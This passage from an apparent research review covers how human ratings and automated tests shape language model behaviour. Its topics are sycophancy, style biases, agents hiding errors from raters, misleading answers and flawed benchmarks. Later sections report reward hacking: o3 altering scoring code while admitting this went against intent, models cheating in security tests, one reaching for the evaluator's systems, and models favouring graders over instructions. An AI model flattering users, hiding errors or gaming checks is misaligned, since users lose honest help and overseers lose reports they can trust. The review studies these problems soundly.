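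Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers when choosing the best of several samples. Neither team measured whether the smallest correction preserves more of a model's helpfulness than a cruder one.

Another possible remedy is to change who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception usually believes it, and so may prefer an answer that repeats it. An independent rater is less likely to share the misconception. The conjecture is untested, but it matters for any company that trains on feedback from its users, because users rate answers to their own prompts.

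### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the model. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

According to OpenAI, the automatic evaluations of the combined update generally looked good too. Users' favorable reactions came from an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Such tests track thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the product.

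The expert testers who had doubts after trying the model by hand did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

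By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could directly observe what it had changed, how the tests came out and when it acted. But its explanation that the changes together weakened the main reward signal was only an early assessment. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part", and it did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

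The episode does show why an A/B test is a poor safeguard against this failure. If users reward flattery when their ratings train a model, they will probably reward it again when their ratings test it. The expert testers were useful because they judged by a different standard, the behavior OpenAI had said it wanted. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results are good.

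### What agreement does to users

Users may like a sycophantic answer because it is good for them, or at least harmless. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models, listed in an earlier version of the study with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers ran all the tests between March and August 2025, so the results describe models that are now more than a year old.

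The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first had 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies from Reddit users or professional columnists. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On every post chosen, the top-voted comment said the poster was in the wrong. The third had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For each set, the researchers measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

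The article's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which appears to mean 49 percentage points and is probably an average over the sets of prompts. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the article reports the models' results as differences from that baseline, averaging 48. The models therefore endorsed the action about 87% of the time, whereas a 48% increase over the human rate would give only 58%. On the Reddit conflicts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases and the human baseline was zero, so a percentage increase cannot be calculated.

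These numbers depend on which posts and replies the researchers counted. The human baseline for the Reddit conflicts is zero only because they selected posts where people had blamed the poster. For the advice questions, the endorsement rate leaves out replies that were neutral or endorsed the action only by implication, so the typical model's rate is based on about 885 of the 3,027 questions. When Cheng and colleagues counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, nine of the 11 models still endorsed users' actions more often than people did, and the other two did so less often.

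The second part of the study tested how agreement affects people. In two experiments, a total of 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In a third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat their actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

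After the live conversation, participants who had talked to the supportive version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for being right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

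Participants nevertheless preferred the supportive replies. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They also didn't seem to notice the bias. After the live conversations and the first of the imagined conflicts, 7% of people in the supportive group described the AI as objective or unbiased without being prompted, about the same as the 8% in the critical group. In a separate comparison, people trusted advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but the advice influenced them just as much.

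The experiments have no neutral condition, which makes the harm harder to judge. Some of the difference may be because criticism made people more apologetic, not because support made them less so. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had at least judged the person to be in the wrong. But the real conflicts were chosen to be ambiguous, and the critical version blamed participants whatever they had done, so some of them may have been right not to apologize.

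Cheng and colleagues argue that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. This is plausible but goes beyond their data, because they did not train a model on their participants' ratings. Their experiments do show that people can give high ratings to advice that leaves them worse at settling a conflict. That result doesn't establish whether the raters made a mistake or valued support more than criticism.

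### Measurements from late 2026

Yang and colleagues published scores in November 2026 for their three small open models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares each model after pretraining with its final version.

| Model | Gives up a correct answer under pushback | Agrees with the user's stated opinion | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66% → 43% | 71% → 92% | 41% → 75% |
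| OLMo 3 7B | 78% → 68% | 72% → 94% | 53% → 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59% → 46% | 72% → 94% | 48% → 74% |

The first test used mathematical and medical questions, with pushback that became more forceful over four steps. In the second, the user described their background and views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The third averages several measures of how models respond to personal questions, such as whether they comfort the user, avoid giving direct guidance or accept the user's framing. Comfort is often appropriate, so a score of 75% does not mean three-quarters of the answers were bad.

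On these tests, the final models defended correct answers better than their pretrained versions did, but they were more likely to echo an opinion or reassure the user. A single sycophancy score would hide this difference. The results also may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are much larger and were trained differently.

Even the improvement on factual questions may be smaller than it looks. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs the model's initial confidence, both measured in log-odds. Suppose a user's suggestion reduces the correct answer's lead over a wrong one by 3. A model that started with a lead of 2 will switch to the wrong answer, while one that started with a lead of 4 will not, although the suggestion shifted both models equally. Post-training tends to make models more confident, so they may change fewer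 answers without giving less weight to what the user says.

In one test by Yao and colleagues, the user objected to a model's correct answer and named a different one without giving a reason. Most of the post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones. If they had been treating the objection as evidence, they should have given up high-confidence answers less often. The researchers conclude that the models were complying with the user rather than updating on new information.

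## What do models learn when raters judge by appearance or cannot check the answer?

Besides agreeing with the user, a model can win raters' approval through length, tone and wording, without giving a better answer. These features are easy to see and often accompany quality. Sometimes raters have little else to judge by, because what matters is hidden from them or takes too long to check. Raters who reward length could have looked past it, but those who see only part of what a model did may approve the wrong thing even if they reason well.

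In both situations, it helps to ask whether raters would stand by the preference if someone pointed it out. A rater who learns that a confident answer was false will probably want to change their vote, but one who learns that they tend to pick longer answers may say that those answers were more informative.

### Length and formatting

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer. To find out why, Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on three sets of preference data (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023). In the one set with human ratings, from OpenAI's WebGPT project, raters chose the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time.

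The reward model turned this slight bias toward longer answers into a strong one. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. Reinforcement learning then lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments).

To see what had improved besides length, the researchers sorted answers into bands of similar length and compared the scores within each band before and after training. Gains within bands made up only 2% of the total gain in reward. That figure is uncertain because few answers from after training were similar in length to those from before. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the share was 15%. The share was higher on the other two datasets, at 53% for upvotes on technical forums and 27% for automatically generated preferences.

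Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. Language models standing in for raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained with the real reward model. Length alone does not explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers, so it added detail instead.

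*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers gave higher ratings to longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Some of the preference for length is therefore probably a preference for information. Raters would probably defend preferring detail but not padding, and a vote for the longer answer could reflect either preference.

Rebalancing the data so that long and short answers won about equally often had mixed results. On the WebGPT data, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the technical forum data, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the model trained on the balanced data gave shorter answers that the AI judges preferred to those from ordinary RLHF. The forum votes evidently contained useful information besides length.

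Length and formatting can also distort public rankings of chatbots. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a ranking that estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style. It adds terms to the site's Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, much as Movva and colleagues held length fixed.

This result is useful, but it does not prove that the original votes were wrong. If a longer answer won because it was more complete, the adjustment can take away some of the credit it deserved. Users can also have a good reason to vote for formatting, such as a numbered list that makes a recipe easier to follow.

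### Overused words

Readers of AI-written text noticed that chatbots used certain words unusually often, such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether raters were responsible. They compared how Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, before and after post-training, continued thousands of medical abstracts from 2020. After post-training, the model used the verb "underscore" about 125 times per million words, up from 4. Its use of "nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but that percentage is unreliable because the model had used the word only once or twice before post-training.

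Juzek and Ward then generated pairs of abstracts on 30 topics. The abstracts in each pair were similar in length, but one contained many of the words that had become more common and the other contained few. They recruited 400 participants from African and Southeast Asian countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit raters there. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left about 4,000 ratings. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

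This preference is probably not due to chance, but it is very small. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, it would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract by 1.1 for each unit of optimization pressure, or by about 2.6 at a pressure of 10. But "underscore" became 29 times as common. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for whole abstracts and the second is for a single word. Still, it suggests that training exaggerated the raters' taste or that something else contributed, such as the sample answers that the post-trained Llama had also learned from.

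Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing the best-known AI words, including "delve", from the experiment because of a growing backlash against those words. An earlier experiment in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) had found that in pairs built around abstracts beginning with "delve", participants preferred the version without the overused words. They may have recognized "delve" as a sign of AI writing, which would suggest that at least some people start to dislike these words once they notice them.

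Other raters might stand by their choice. Juzek and Ward point out that raters and chatbot users may have different expectations about vocabulary. Users' annoyance would then reflect a difference in taste, and the raters would have nothing to correct.

### Loss of variety

A chatbot asked repeatedly for a joke may keep telling the same few. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy in 2025, attribute this partly to typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their evidence that, even when two answers are equally correct, raters tend to favor the one a pretrained model is more likely to produce.

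The RLHF formula shows how such a preference reduces variety. Suppose that all of a model's jokes are equally funny, but raters' preference for the familiar adds a bonus to each joke's score:

bonus = α × ln(p)

Here p is the starting model's probability of telling the joke, and α is the strength of the bias. Training multiplies p by exp(bonus/β), so the new probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β. The table uses an α of 0.2, which means raters pick the most common joke over the rarest 57% of the time.

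| Joke | Before training | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| D | 10% | 1% | 0.02% |

More ratings would not help, because even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would include the bonus.

None of these raters clearly made a mistake. Someone comparing two equally funny jokes can reasonably pick the more familiar one. The problem appears only when training turns many such choices into a rule for every conversation. Raters who understood this might stand by each vote and still object to a chatbot that tells everyone the same joke. Changing individual labels would be an odd remedy, since the missing instruction is about the whole set of answers.

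*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several jokes with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This changes neither the labels nor the model, so any variety it recovers must still have been available in the trained model.

Post-training does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on sample answers can make a model's output either less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the data. Earlier research that it reviews links preference training more consistently to a loss of variety.

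### Confidence that hides errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They told several language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. They asked crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

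| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No particular tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most errors according to the researchers. The researchers were not neutral, since they were testing their own hypothesis, but their error counts would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap this large. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

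Another group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality and gave the cautious ones the lowest ratings. But the experiment is a poor test of whether people dislike expressions of uncertainty, because the models were told to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. A rater might dislike such answers and still welcome a precise statement of doubt, such as a warning that one date in an otherwise reliable answer may be wrong.

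If raters penalize doubt and miss confident errors, training on their ratings will encourage a model to sound sure whether or not it is right. That would damage its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward. That comparison does not isolate the raters' influence, and tests that reward guessing could have a similar effect.

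Hosking and colleagues offer weak evidence about RLHF itself. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But this is only one model, and they did not compare it with a version from before RLHF.

Raters would probably not endorse this preference. The crowdworkers' job was to find errors, so missing one was a failure by their own standard. They could have caught more with extra effort, but they earned only £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked against a list of error types. For many tasks people now give AI models, a thorough check would take hours or require information the rater cannot get.

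### When the rater sees only part of what happened

In 2017, researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The raters watched from a single camera angle, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters wanted the right thing and accurately judged what they saw, but they would have voted differently if they had seen the hand from a second camera.

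*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which a rater sees part of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the agent by the average value of the possibilities. Ordinary RLHF treats that judgment as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximize how good its work appears.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success brings the total to 11, and a failure that appears in the log brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace. The rater dislikes hidden failures even more than visible ones, so the total is then −5.

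If the log does not mention CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. Stopping after the driver would be worth 1 point. Suppose the rater considers the two explanations equally likely. The silent log then looks worth the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. If half of all attempts succeed, the two strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Success | Failure, as it looks | Failure, in fact | Average, as it looks | Average, in fact |
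|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −2 | −5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

RLHF will train the agent to hide errors, because hiding them scores 4.5 and reporting them scores 3.5, even though the rater would be better off with honest reports. Under these assumptions, reporting errors scores higher only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The problem is that the rater is wrong about how the agent behaves. If the rater knew that this agent always tried to install CUDA and always hid its errors, the rater would score a silent log as low as it deserved, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors.

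Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. Suppose only 10% of attempts to install CUDA succeed and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best strategy is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point. But this leaves a silent log, which the rater values at −4.4 points. Trying to install CUDA with error messages on is worth −2.5 points on average, and the rater values it correctly because the log shows what happened. RLHF therefore chooses this attempt, even though it will probably fail.

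Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and the wasteful show of honesty "overjustification". They prove that if RLHF settles on a strategy that looks best but is not truly best, at least one of the two must occur. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the truly best strategy does not also look best. The argument starts from an identity:

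apparent value − actual value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The strategy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower actual value than the truly best strategy. The gap between apparent and actual value is therefore larger, so the rater must overestimate the agent more or underestimate it less. "Deceptive" here means only that training systematically produces false beliefs in the rater, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

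A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could account for those beliefs when learning the reward. This led to the best strategy in three of four simulated cases, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the example in the table because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so no comparison can reveal whether the rater values the two successes differently.

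In this model, the rater would certainly reject the preference for hidden errors, because the points represent what the rater actually wants. The math does not show how often real raters are in this position.

### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. On a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. On a programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their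 own.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

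| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. The models barely became more accurate. People did not put in less effort, since readers used the full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people wrote for it.

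Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in their 2026 ICLR blog-track post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that much of this may come from bugs in the training setup. They found in the code for the reading task that the model had received only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o to check, they estimated that 86–89% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could only judge answers by how plausible the argument sounded.

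Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%.

They also ran the new model with the shortened passages. It learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward increased. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result. The choice of model or prompts must also have mattered, so the original result seems fragile.

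Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that they had designed the reward models to be flawed because real raters often lack time to check a long article. They added that they had never trained or prompted the model to deceive people, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They stand by their conclusion but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

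This is a better defense of hiding the passage from the reward model than of shortening it for the model being trained. A rater who has no time to read an article is a realistic problem, similar to the rater with the incomplete log. But when the model being trained lacks the information to answer, it can hardly earn reward by being right, so training can improve almost nothing except its persuasiveness. Developers would normally try to avoid that. The original paper did not mention either limitation.

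The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the models after RLHF still holds for the particular models tested, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. But the evidence no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect on the reading task. On the programming task, the critics found that the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun that experiment, though, and would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

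The critics also do not dispute that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people. Their corrected experiment tested whether accuracy rises along with reward, not whether the remaining errors become harder to spot. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly could still be more persuasive on the other 28% than it was before training. To find out, researchers would have to show people the corrected model's wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues did with the original model's.

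## When does cheating by a model expose a faulty test or instruction?

Automatic tests avoid some of the problems with human raters, because a confident tone has no effect on a program. But people still write the tests and can get them wrong.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats every such check as a lossy summary of what its author wants. The check reduces many considerations to one score, so work of very different quality can earn the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument both pass a check of only the final answer. Training then favors whichever is easier to produce.

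In an early example, an AI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to drive in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying a stated goal without achieving its purpose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells the case from a 2020 collection by DeepMind researchers.

The agent's designers had the right goal but measured it the wrong way. The agent could not have known that the measure didn't match the goal. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented. METR's tests of newer models, which do understand such things, come up below.

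NIST, the US standards agency, asks that a scoring function capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. A test can fail to capture that intent even if no model cheats on it.

### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model never sees. Those tests come from the change the project's developers made. OpenAI put the set together in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

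OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the problems.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
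| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests look for a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a working fix with another name fails. |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The developers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers one, and the tests check all three. |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems would be 16% of the benchmark even if all the others were sound. The research organization Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

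The developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, and the tests did that. The error came later, when other people used the same tests to define success for any solution, and the expert reviewers did not catch it.

A test that rejects good work can also reward something its designers did not want. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, so a fix based on the description alone was unlikely to pass. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, which it had apparently learned from release notes in its training data.

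OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Engineers marked 34.1% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 27.4%. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

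Some of those passes probably came from tests that were too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Others may have come from looking up the answer. Rogero cites a study by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked for lenient tests in the older benchmark. METR paid maintainers of three of the 12 projects to review changes that models had written, and the maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests. Maintainers can reject a change for reasons that weren't in the bug report, such as coding style, so a rejection does not always mean that the tests missed a bug.

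### Grading that rewards guessing

A test can mark every answer correctly and still encourage bad behavior. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are one reason models confidently state falsehoods. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never lowers its score by guessing.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both can answer 60 of the questions correctly without guessing, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. On those 40, one model answers "I don't know" and the other always guesses.

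| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

The usual score ranks the guesser higher, although it made 30 false statements and the other model made none.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for errors and stating it in the instructions. The test's author picks a threshold t, the confidence a model should have before it answers. An error then costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

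p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model scores best by answering when it is confident enough and otherwise admitting it does not know. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 used in the table. (The paper lists 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero removes the penalty and restores the usual grading.

The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its rubric, an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

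Grading is only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues also show that pretraining would produce some errors even if the training text contained none, because many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument about grading is about why such errors survive post-training. The researchers show that guessing raises a model's score when wrong answers aren't penalized, but they did not train models with and without the penalty to measure how much difference it makes.

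Clear instructions alone may not stop a model from guessing. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Rules that contradict each other

Written behavior rules can also fail by requiring two things that no answer can provide together. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts by looking for requests on which models diverge. They reasoned that models trained on an unclear rule will respond differently where it is unclear.

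The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers took a varied subset of about 300,000.

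Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus rated each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. On more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

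Models from different companies may diverge because their developers want different things. Claude models, for example, tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's tended to prioritize efficiency. Comparing five OpenAI models is more telling because the company trained them all to follow the same published rules. Three AI judges checked the models' answers against those rules and decided by majority vote. All five models broke the rules, or came too close to call, in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios. The share was 5.1% in scenarios where the five disagreed strongly. It rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

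When five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Zhang and colleagues read the scenarios and found cases where the rules conflict. For example, if a user asks for risky information that also has a legitimate research use, refusing goes against the rule to "assume best intentions", and helping goes against the safety rules.

The three judges often disagreed about what the rules required. Each pair gave the same verdict 68–77% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their overall agreement was 0.42. In one scenario, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two established theories was itself inaccurate.

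That disagreement is evidence that the rules are ambiguous, but it also makes the violation counts less reliable. The percentages also can't be applied to ordinary use, because the researchers wrote every scenario to provoke a conflict.

### Cheating by models that know the rules

In the cases so far, the specification is mostly to blame. It is harder to blame the specification when a model can state what the test's designer wanted and cheats anyway. METR saw this in 2025 while testing o3 on programming and AI research tasks. On some tasks, o3 altered the scoring program or copied the correct answer from it instead of doing the work. After o3 planned one such cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

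METR then tried adding instructions to one task, running o3 20 times with each. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 70% |

With only 20 runs per row, the differences could easily be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one case of a person cheating this way. A few people found simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

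This task was an extreme case. Across one large set of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because o3 could read the entire scoring program in those tasks. On some tasks, o3 did not identify its exploit as cheating and consistently described it as what the user wanted.

More recent evidence is also mixed. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup. Because of the cheating, METR could not produce a usable estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR believes that the exact wording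 of a task also affects how often models cheat.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests that allow models to hack some targets but not others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently do it more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some models may have misunderstood the rules, which is plausible in a test that asks for hacking.

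A faulty test and misconduct by a model can also occur together. AISI once set up a test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model responded by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI was at fault for the error, but no reasonable reading of the task allowed that response.

Even when a model knowingly cheats, the cause may be a faulty test used in its training rather than the test on which it was caught. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. It probably learned to cheat earlier, on training tests that rewarded cheating. A 2026 experiment described by Rogero supports this explanation. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, taught o3 what users and developers preferred and what a grading program would score highly. They then gave it cases where human instructions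 conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favored the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

Cheating reveals little about what people want when the model already had that information. Such cheating is better evidence that training at some point rewarded passing the test more than following the instructions.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

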